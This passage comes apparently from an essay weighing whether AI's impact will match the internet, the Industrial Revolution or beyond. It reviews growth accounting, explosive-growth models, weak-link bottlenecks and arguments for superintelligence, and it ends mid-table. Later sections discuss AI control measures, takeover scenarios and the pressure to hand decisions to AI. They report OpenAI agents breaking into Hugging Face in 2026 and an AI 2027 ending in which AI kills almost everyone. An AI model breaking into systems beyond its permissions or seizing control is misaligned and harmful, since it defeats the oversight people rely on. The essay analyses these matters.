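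Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much one technology contributed to growth. They add the growth that came from investing in that kind of equipment to the gains in total factor productivity from making or using it. Crafts (2004) did this for British steam power in *Steam as a general purpose technology*. The table compares his estimates with those that David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel published in 2013 for American information technology.

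| Technology | Period | Percentage points a year added to labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Information technology in the United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

Aghion and Bunel's figure for electricity in Europe is 1.3 points a year. Computing contributed more before 1995 than steam did in its best decades. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) drew attention to this early contribution, which makes the puzzle in Solow's remark seem to be more about what economists had expected of computers than about computers themselves.

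Steam's early effect on growth was tiny, adding up to about 1% over the seventy years to 1830, even though James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769. The IMF (2025) attributes the delay to the small share of the economy that used steam and the need for workers to move into factories before the full benefits could be realised. By the same multiplication that Acemoglu uses, if the industries using steam made up 5% of the economy and steam cut their costs by 20% over thirty years, the whole economy would gain only 1%, or about 0.03 percentage points a year, even if steam transformed individual mills. The engines also needed improvement. According to Crafts, steam realised its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850, and its effect on growth peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

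The Industrial Revolution can still be a 9, partly because it was much more than steam. It also included spinning machines, cheap iron, canals and the factory, and many early mills ran on water. Growth accounting also leaves out some of what steam made possible. In *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg examine the Corliss engine, an efficient American steam engine of the 19th century. Water power was cheap and abundant, but it tied factories to places with the right rivers and hills. Steam allowed factories to move, which contributed to the growth of industrial cities.

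The table's figures add up to a gain of about 29% in British labour productivity from steam over 150 years, and about 42% in American labour productivity from information technology over 38 years. By that measure, information technology had a much larger effect than steam. Silver's scale ranks something broader and more permanent than a contribution to annual growth, so AI's productivity figures up to 2040 may not be enough to distinguish an 8 from the early decades of a 9. Baily and colleagues use the dynamo, the generator behind electrification, as their model for a technology that keeps improving and prompting further inventions, and such a technology can look small for a long time.

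Productivity figures also leave out much of what people get from the internet, because many online services are free. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to go without such services. The median answer for a year was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. For Facebook, they made some participants follow through on their choice, and the median user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

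These amounts do not measure how much richer the internet made people. Losing search would be hard partly because shops, employers and public offices now assume that everyone has it. People would also demand huge sums to live without electricity or piped water. GDP understates the value of all these technologies, so the value it misses is a poor reason to rank the internet above the other 8s.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

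Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might help redesign the factory around it. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes this kind of reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the project, a Californian research group, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans.

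Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan, often without telling the hospital. AI is so general, and so much like a person to work with, that people can use it at work almost as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

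He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures probably measure different things, since "clinical decisions" can include small ones, but the two sides still agree on little, even about how much doctors use chatbots now.

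Alexander's larger argument requires only that AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI early. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models. If those models sped up AI research until they far exceeded humans, the companies could use them to remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by helping officials simplify bureaucratic procedures. He also denies that twenty years of work on self-driving cars shows a natural limit on the speed of progress, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months and future AI systems might need as little practice. That is a fair point about learning, although teenagers already have sixteen years' experience of the physical world when they start.

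In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access to a technology is different from its spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million, and neither number shows what people used it for. At first they dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as an illusion that accompanies every new technology, but by September 2025 they thought it had a real cause. In the 1990s people got used to the internet at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to become affordable. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made AI spread only slightly faster.

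Suppose a technology takes thirty years to transform an economy: five for people to get access, ten for them to learn to use it well, and fifteen for organisations and laws to change. Instant access would cut the total only to twenty-five. To transform the economy much faster than electricity did, AI would have to shorten the other two periods as well. It could help do so because, unlike an electric motor, it can teach its own users and write the software that connects it to a company's records. But it cannot accept legal liability for a patient's care or vote for a new law.

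Narayanan and Kapoor say much less about Alexander's claim that AI could transform itself inside the companies that build it. They think self-improvement will not produce superintelligence because better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. This is a good argument about hospitals but a weaker one about AI companies, which need no customer's permission to use their models in their own research. AI companies are instead limited by the supply of computing power, the time experiments take, and any knowledge AI can gain only from real-world use.

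### Could people stay in control?

Even if firms adopted AI slowly, its impact would not stop at level 8 or 9 if it took control away from people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to argue that people will keep control, which someone could doubt while accepting that adoption will be slow. They say that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans have always gained power from their tools. In their view, as AI improves, the people who use it become more capable too. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

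To control AI, as they describe it, developers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use so that a person can step in, and give it only the access its task requires. These measures don't depend on giving AI good values, which researchers call alignment. For example, companies protect their staff against fraudulent emails with filters, browser warnings and training. A model that refused to write suspicious emails would help less, because it can't distinguish a fraudulent email from an honest one without information about who is asking and why.

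Alexander accepts such measures for systems near the human level. He doubts they would work against much more capable ones, for the same reason that a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies secure their computers but also try hard to make sure their own agents are loyal.

Narayanan and Kapoor were too confident when they wrote in 2025 that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In July 2026, OpenAI agents far less capable than the superintelligence Alexander has in mind broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents and moved to contain them, which is the kind of recovery Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But the break-in is some evidence against their view that people can keep control with ordinary security methods.

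They are confident partly because they believe AI will rarely outperform skilled people by as much as it does at chess. They predicted that it would not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that humans keep breaking their own records, so there is no reason to assume today's best is the limit. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't contradict the exact prediction, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, but it seems to considerably weaken the idea that skilled persuaders are already close to the limit.

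### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the statement's first draft. Both sides agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, which makes level 8 the minimum for both. They also agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move on to other tasks.

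All of them thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought AI might beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not run critical systems on its own, and that a secret, rapid rise in AI capability would be dangerous.

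According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the two sides disagree about where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers have to learn from each round of real use before they can take the next step. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. The *AI 2027* authors think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

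Narayanan and Kapoor also say there that their view will have failed or lost its use if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade. Two months earlier, in a footnote in their newsletter, they had admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly improved its own design. This concession is larger than its place in a footnote suggests, because in the same article they said that self-improvement was not a crux for them.

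They also revisited the name, writing that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world but would not have conveyed that they were offering an alternative to the usual talk of superintelligence. They stressed that normal technologies can have unpredictable effects, such as people forming relationships with chatbots. This partly answers the complaint in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

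It does not answer the objection of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who argues in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of his forecast about capability and still reject that conclusion, since they expect the later stages to take decades anyway.

Although Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they say in the joint statement that it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as the Industrial Revolution led to machines doing most physical work. That would be a 9 by the forecasting panel's examples, so they make a much better case that AI will be an 8 in 2040 than that it will stay at 8.

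## The case for change as large as the Industrial Revolution

Some economists and forecasters expect AI to reach level 9 because it could supply workers, which electricity and computers could not. Earlier machines made workers more productive, but people still had to run them, and the number of people grows slowly however much a country invests. If AI systems and robots could do every job, companies could expand their workforce as they now expand their factories. The economy might then grow ten times as fast as it does today.

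### Why growth stopped accelerating

The production function that economists use to measure productivity, *Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), also helps to explain growth over thousands of years, with *A* standing for the stock of ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of capital or labour. A country could therefore double its output by doubling its factories and workers, because the new factories could use the existing designs. If it also doubled its stock of ideas, output would quadruple.

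Growth can therefore keep accelerating if extra output leads to more of all three inputs. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argues that this was true for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Annual growth in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

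The economist Michael Kremer found some support for this account in five regions that had no contact with one another for about ten thousand years. By 1500, the regions' ranking by level of technology exactly matched their ranking by starting population. But five regions are a very small sample, and Eurasia also had better crops and animals to domesticate, which could also explain its lead. The early growth figures are very uncertain, so growth may have jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, instead of rising gradually.

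From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more workers. Those countries could still accumulate capital, but each extra machine added less. If capital's share of income is one third, doubling the capital without adding workers raises output by only 26%. Davidson gives the example of laptops, which make people more productive until everyone has one, after which more laptops add nothing. American output per head has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1880, including while electricity and computers spread.

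### If machines could do all the work

AI that could replace any worker would turn labour into a kind of capital. The production function would become *Y* = *A* × *K*^β, where *K* includes the AI systems and robots. If duplicating every machine would double output, β is 1.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show that growth would then accelerate even though new ideas are getting harder to find. They use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises *A* by about 25%. Doubling both capital and research would therefore multiply output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Since output would more than double, the economy could afford the next doubling sooner. With a fixed human workforce, the same investment would multiply output by only 1.26 × 1.25, or about 1.6, and growth would slow. Growth accelerates only if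 β is above 0.68, the value at which output exactly doubles.

Taken literally, this model makes output infinite within a finite time. Davidson replies that a model can be useful for a while without being true forever, and that some other models predict very fast growth without ever reaching infinity.

Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Going from 3% to 30% would be a tenfold increase in the growth rate, as large as the entire increase between 1400 and the early 20th century. Growth that fast would clearly make AI a 9. But AI could also be a 9 with much slower growth, because the Industrial Revolution never brought world growth anywhere near 30%.

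Explosive growth might not require new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, at 2023 prices, enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. If AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and each AI worker were as productive as the average American worker, investing about 20% of output could make the economy grow by more than 30% a year. Western countries have often invested that share of their output.

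This result depends heavily on how much computing the brain does. If it does ten times as much, a high but not absurd estimate, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. Erdil and Besiroglu expect cheaper hardware to help, since its price halves about every two and a half years. At that pace, a tenfold fall would take about eight years. But they leave out the cost of robots, and an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000.

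### How likely is it?

Davidson thinks there is at least a 30% chance that people will develop sufficiently advanced AI early enough this century, and at least a one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying these gives at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100, though elsewhere in the same report he puts it at about 30%. He wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, so his doubts about whether the AI will arrive in time now look dated, but his doubts about its economic effects do not depend on how capable today's models are.

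Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident about those effects. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all tasks, and that any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low. They warn against combining the objections as if they were independent. If very capable AI is good at solving problems, it will probably overcome several bottlenecks, but if it is less useful than expected, several could remain.

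Older economic data showed little sign of approaching explosive growth. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether information technology was leading towards it. With American data up to about 2014, five tests were negative and two suggested a date around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 because of these results, but did not change it much for the second half of the century.

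*GATE* (2025) describes a simulator that Epoch AI built to explore these questions. In the simulation, the economy invests in chips and research on better hardware and algorithms. These investments determine "effective compute", the computing power available for AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Some of this compute trains better models, which can do more kinds of task, and the rest runs more copies of them. The models' work raises output, part of which pays for more computing. Users choose how well AI's work can make up for a shortage of human work, how quickly companies can build data centres, and whether people who lose their jobs move to other tasks or leave the workforce for good.

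In *GATE*, growth accelerates under some assumptions and runs into a shortage of energy, land or human labour under others. The standard version probably makes growth too fast in one respect, because a single planner with perfect foresight decides how much the whole economy invests. Real investors are uncertain, and other people get much of the benefit of the research they pay for. Users can switch on corrections for both problems. The bias is less clear in other respects, because the model ignores shortages of training data, which makes AI progress look easier, but also ignores technical progress outside AI, which would add to growth. *GATE* is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for estimating how likely a 9 is.

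### The last tasks

The main objection to explosive growth is that AI might do almost everything but leave a few essential tasks to people, and those tasks could hold back the whole economy. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As machines take over some tasks, those tasks become cheap and make up a smaller share of spending. The tasks that remain difficult make up a growing share, so progress in them determines how fast the economy grows. In this model, machines could do nearly everything without growth becoming explosive, but it does become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research.

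How much these weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, an unlimited amount of one task cannot make up for a complete lack of another. Suppose that it is 0.5, that all tasks are equally important, and that *x* is the amount of work that goes into each task. Output is then

*Y* = 1 / (average of 1/*x* over all tasks).

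At the start, *x* is 1 for every task, so output is also 1. Suppose AI then does half the tasks in unlimited quantities for free, so 1/*x* falls to zero for those tasks. If people stay in their old jobs, *x* is still 1 for the other half, the average of 1/*x* is 0.5, and output doubles. If the displaced people move to the remaining tasks, *x* rises to 2 for each of them, the average falls to 0.25, and output quadruples.

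With 90% of tasks free, the average is 0.1 if people stay in their current tasks, and output rises tenfold. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets ten times as much work, so the average falls to 0.01 and output rises a hundredfold. The table also shows the results for an elasticity of 0.3, at which the remaining tasks limit output more.

| Tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, people stay put | Elasticity 0.5, people move | Elasticity 0.3, people stay put | Elasticity 0.3, people move |
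|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating the first half of tasks multiplies output by at most four, while automating the next 40% can multiply it by another 25. Whether AI's impact is an 8 or a 9 therefore depends on the last tasks. If AI doubled output over thirty years, it would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. That is more than information technology added in its best decade, but it still looks like a strong 8. A hundredfold increase over the same period would add about 17 points a year and would certainly be a 9.

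The difference between the columns also shows that the gain depends heavily on whether people can change jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu reach the hundredfold figure by assuming that everyone moves and is equally good at the remaining work. A translator can't become an electrician overnight, so the true gain would probably lie between the two columns. The supply of computing hardware would also limit how much work AI could do. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

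### How long the last tasks could take

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimate how much output would rise if AI did certain kinds of work for free. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output would rise by less than 1% if AI did all software work, which is about 2% of the American economy. It would rise by about 18% if AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, or by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5. These estimates assume that displaced workers do not move to other work.

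To study the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over. It estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If these numbers are even roughly right, they support the weak-link argument, because growth did not accelerate during that period. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and one of their main results is sensitive to it. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, but if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

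They then simulate the future in two ways. In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether everything can eventually be automated or 3% of tasks will always need a human. In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

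The second simulation suggests that a growth explosion could take around forty years even after machines throughout the economy began to improve as fast as computers. Its dates are not forecasts, because growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, about double its long-run rate. The explosion takes so long because, as Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the vast majority of weak links must disappear before growth accelerates much. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

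Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links account for most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts. But people who accept that weak links exist can still disagree about how soon AI will remove them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper that it discusses. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider.

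Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that the last tasks would take very long to automate. Each remaining task becomes more valuable as others are automated, so companies have more reason to automate it. Even if AI took over tasks at a steady pace, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast near the end. They think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effects on growth and full automation.

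The elasticity is hard to determine from existing evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but these measure substitution between capital and labour, while the argument depends on substitution between tasks. When firms can move a task from people to machines, capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The estimates are therefore compatible with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

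### Land, laws and human service

Physical limits would also constrain growth eventually, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are still far away. People use roughly a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Even without using resources more efficiently, they say, the economy could grow about a hundredfold, which would take nearly eighteen years at 30% a year.

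The calculation shows that physics alone does not rule out explosive growth, but the land it includes has farms and forests that few people would want to give up. The speed of construction may be a more immediate problem. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Explosive growth would be about three times as fast, and there would be no richer country to copy technology from.

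Second Thoughts describes a scenario that avoids some of these limits. In 2055, ten thousand robots go to Ceres, a dwarf planet in the asteroid belt, where permits and the loss of human jobs would not slow them down. Their number doubles every year and later every six months, reaching ten trillion by 2075. The scenario illustrates how quickly a workforce could grow if it could build itself, but it assumes that robots can already maintain an entire industrial economy without help.

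Governments could limit the training of powerful models or require people to supervise AI in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would delay explosive growth for decades, because AI could bring enormous economic and military advantages and will become cheaper to train. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers often got both out of the country between the 1780s and the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans as futile.

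That example is more convincing about bans on technology than about rules for using it. A law that requires a doctor to approve every treatment can work without stopping anyone from copying a model, and it leaves a human task in every hospital. Davidson replies that only one country would need to remove such obstacles. But a country with 5% of world output that grew by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would take nearly thirteen years to produce half of the world's output. World growth would stay well below 30% until then.

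Some tasks might remain human because customers prefer it. Computers play chess better than any person, but people still pay to watch human champions, and many might want a human therapist or teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu think this applies to 5–10% of today's tasks, too few to prevent an enormous increase in output. They calculate that output could rise eightfold even if it applied to 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was only one third. That calculation assumes that everyone moves into the jobs where customers want a human. The whole increase would also have to happen within about eight years to produce growth of 30% a year.

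They add that GDP might not be the right measure in such a world. Military power, energy use or computer chip production could grow explosively even if people spent most of their money on one another's services. Since Silver's levels measure effects on society, not only on GDP, AI could still be a 9 in that case.

### Two readings of the growth scenarios

A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas was one sign that these ideas had spread beyond AI circles. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr show American output per person since 1870 and four possible paths to 2050.

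| Scenario | Output per head up to 2050 |
|---|---|
| AI continues the historical pattern | Grows by about 1.9% a year |
| AI gives a modest boost | Grows by an extra 0.3 points a year for a decade |
| Benign singularity | Rises almost without limit as machines learn to produce everything |
| Extinction | Falls to zero after hostile machines surpass humans |

The modest boost would make output per head about 3% higher than it would otherwise have been, or a few thousand dollars a year by 2050. Wynne and Derr call this the more reasonable scenario and find little evidence for giving much weight to the two extremes. Their 0.3 points is the bottom of a range estimated by Goldman Sachs economists, whose median estimate is 1.5 points. Even the median would raise output per head by only about 16% over a decade, far less than a 9 would require.

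Richey complains in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two singularity lines aren't based on any model or data. He is right, although Wynne and Derr label both lines as hypothetical. The chart shows that economists at the Dallas Fed thought the extremes worth drawing, but it is no evidence that either is likely.

The AI Futures Project takes rapid change much more seriously in "AI 2040", its continuation of *AI 2027*. Although he strongly favours faster growth and technological progress, Pethokoukis (2026) objects in *Superintelligence soon* that the economic argument "isn't great" even for readers who accept the technological one. He adapts a legal maxim about lying witnesses to argue that if one key premise of a scenario is absurd, readers can treat the whole scenario as absurd.

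This rule is too harsh for a forecast, because some parts of a forecast can be right even if others are wrong. AI could surpass humans in research, or become dangerous, while the economy was still growing by 3% a year. But the scenario's policy recommendations that depend on extremely fast growth are only as convincing as its explanation of how the last weak links disappear.

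## The case for superintelligence

AI could reach level 10 even if the economy never grew explosively. Silver defines level 10 by who holds the dominant position on Earth. Humans hold that position mainly because they think, plan and cooperate better than other animals. Machines that did these things much better than humans might take the position, or secure it for the few people who directed the machines.

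The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought people would probably build one by the end of the 20th century.

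The philosopher David Chalmers set out the steps more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). People build AI as intelligent as a human, then AI more intelligent than any human, and that leads to systems as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allows that a disaster, a decision to stop or some limit on intelligence could interrupt the sequence. He expects AI to pass the human level because people will probably reach that level by a method they can extend. If larger models and more computing power got AI that far, even larger models should take it further. Copying a human brain couldn't be extended in this way, since a more accurate copy would be no cleverer than the original.

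Bostrom's *Superintelligence* focuses more on what such a system could do. He introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that whoever has it could dominate the world. With his additions, the argument for a 10 is as follows.

1. AI can exceed the best humans in most kinds of thinking.
2. Its owners can make many copies of it and run them faster than a human brain.
3. Greater intelligence brings greater power over the world.
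4. Control of the future therefore passes to AI, or to whoever directs it.

### Exceeding humans, in many copies

Computers have beaten the best humans at chess for decades, and in late 2026 AI seemed to be overtaking them in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the claim as unverified. thezvi, in *AI #196*, considers the hypothesis proved, and reports that Anthropic has shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

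Mathematics is one of the tasks Acemoglu would call easy to learn, since a computer can check each attempt. In the same post, thezvi calls AI models "remarkably bad" at writing, which has no such test. The evidence that AI can exceed humans is therefore much stronger in some domains than in others. To reach a 10, AI would have to exceed humans in the domains that bring power, such as strategy, persuasion and engineering.

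Bostrom notes that a neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles in the same time. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once, so AI won't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. But even a mind that ran 10,000 times faster could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours for it would equal about four and a half years for a person.

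The ability to copy AI models may matter even more. A hospital that needs another surgeon has to wait years for someone to train, whereas a company can copy a trained model in seconds. Each copy needs computing power to run, so a company with a fixed amount has to choose between more copies and faster ones. The copies also share gaps in knowledge, so if one is wrong about how a disease spreads, the others probably are too.

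### From intelligence to power

Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but as Bostrom points out, their survival now depends on what humans decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, makes a similar comparison with ants. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes his point that people who build a skyscraper on top of an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants.

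These comparisons leave out how humans became powerful. A person alone in a forest can't do much. Humans came to dominate because each generation kept what earlier ones had learned and huge numbers of strangers could work together. But AI systems might have both advantages from the start, since they already learn from humanity's writing and could cooperate in large numbers.

A more serious objection is that the cleverest people don't run the world. Presidents and billionaires are rarely the best scientists, and they needed luck, ambition and other people's trust as well as intelligence. One could reply that the cleverest person is only a little cleverer than many others and can be in only one place at a time, limits that a superintelligence might not share.

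thezvi complains that many objections of this kind would also rule out human civilisation. If a mind could not affect the world without a strong body, neither could an investor who sits at a desk all day. An AI system could likewise pay people to do what it needed.

People might give up control to AI even if it never tried to take it. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks many stories about AI taking over confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance, according to the Chinese news site IT之家. He is right that a system can be good at solving problems without wanting to rule anyone, but competition could still push people to hand over decisions. Suppose that AI manages companies better than any person can. A company that lets it make decisions immediately will do better than one that waits for a human to approve them, and the slower company will lose customers until it drops the approvals.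 thezvi expects this kind of competition to affect armies and governments too.

Thezvi's *AI #197* argues that the pressure to hand over control to AI systems would remain strong even if they did what people wanted. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also opposes a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams reports that Wang thinks people can avoid one, but probably only if the whole industry changes course.

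People can delegate decisions without losing control. Shareholders let managers run a company but can dismiss them, because they can judge the results and courts will enforce their rights. If AI ran the company and also prepared the accounts, advised the judges and ran the police, people would find it much harder to judge its results or enforce their right to dismiss it. Whether people lose control therefore depends on how many institutions they hand over to AI, as well as on how intelligent it is.

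### Would a 9 last?

thezvi thinks a 9 would soon lead to a 10 because an AI system able to change the world as much as farming did would either be superintelligent already or be able to help build something that was. Earlier inventions at level 9 could not do this. Farming fed the people who eventually invented the steam engine, but that took about ten thousand years, and ploughs did none of the inventing.

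However, AI could transform the economy without being exceptionally intelligent. Billions of AI systems, each about as capable as an ordinary clerk or technician, could produce the rapid growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. But they might not be able to invent superintelligence, just as a crowd of average chess players can't beat a grandmaster by outnumbering him.

AI might stop at level 9 if it surpassed people only at tasks that are easy to test, and not at tasks like diplomacy or running a company. I think this is the most plausible technical reason for it to stop there, although AI's improvement at mathematics and programming might lead to better ways of learning.

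Further progress could also become too expensive, but a 9 would make the world much richer. If each improvement cost ten times as much as the one before, an economy that had grown a hundredfold could pay for two more improvements with the same share of its output. Costs would have to rise very steeply to end AI progress permanently.

People could also agree not to build superintelligence. In the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti proposed an international treaty to ban it. A treaty that still allowed human-level AI would keep the world at 9 by law. It would have to last while companies and governments everywhere had AI that could help them break it. The same AI might also help inspectors catch them.

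Part of the disagreement is only about definitions, since thezvi would count machines much smarter than humans as a 10 even if people stayed in charge.

Recent progress gives thezvi's view less support than one might expect. Models have passed the point at which he expected AI to reach at least a 9, but by late 2026 AI had not changed life nearly as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did. He gave no deadline, so this does not refute him, but AI's effects clearly lag behind the models' capabilities. A 10 could lag behind a 9 in the same way. One of his readers commented that superintelligence might well come, but not within our lifetimes.

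### Newman's slow route

The scenario in *AI 2027* unfolds within a few years. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes its worse ending, in which an AI system spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, considers predictions of massive change in the next few years unrealistic, but he sees a strong case that people will create level-10 AI within fifty years.

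Newman expects the decisive change to come when AI becomes more adaptable than people. When machines take over one job, people retrain for another, but eventually AI might learn the new job before they do. He compares this threshold to the point when a virus starts to spread. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, 1,000 new cases shrink to about 120 after twenty rounds of infection, whereas at 1.1 they grow to about 6,700.

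He looks at computing in steps of 25 years to show how close the threshold might be. In 1950 computers could not play a decent game of checkers. By 2000 one had beaten the world chess champion, and by 2025 AI was surpassing elite humans in mathematics and programming competitions. He finds it hard to believe that another fifty years would not produce AI that would look like science fiction today. However, nearly all his examples are software, and his route to level 10 also requires robots and new materials.

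One reader doubts that AI is becoming more adaptable at all. GPT-4o turned their father's handwritten documents into gibberish, and Gemini 3 later transcribed them well enough to be useful. But the family could do little to teach the older model and had to wait for a new one. Robots on a distant asteroid would have to solve unexpected problems without waiting for the next release.

Newman imagines robots that bring mining and manufacturing equipment to Ceres and double both the equipment and their own number each year. In this scenario, better materials, fusion power and economies of scale cut the doubling time to six months in 2065.

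| Year | Doublings since landing | Robots |
|---|---|---|
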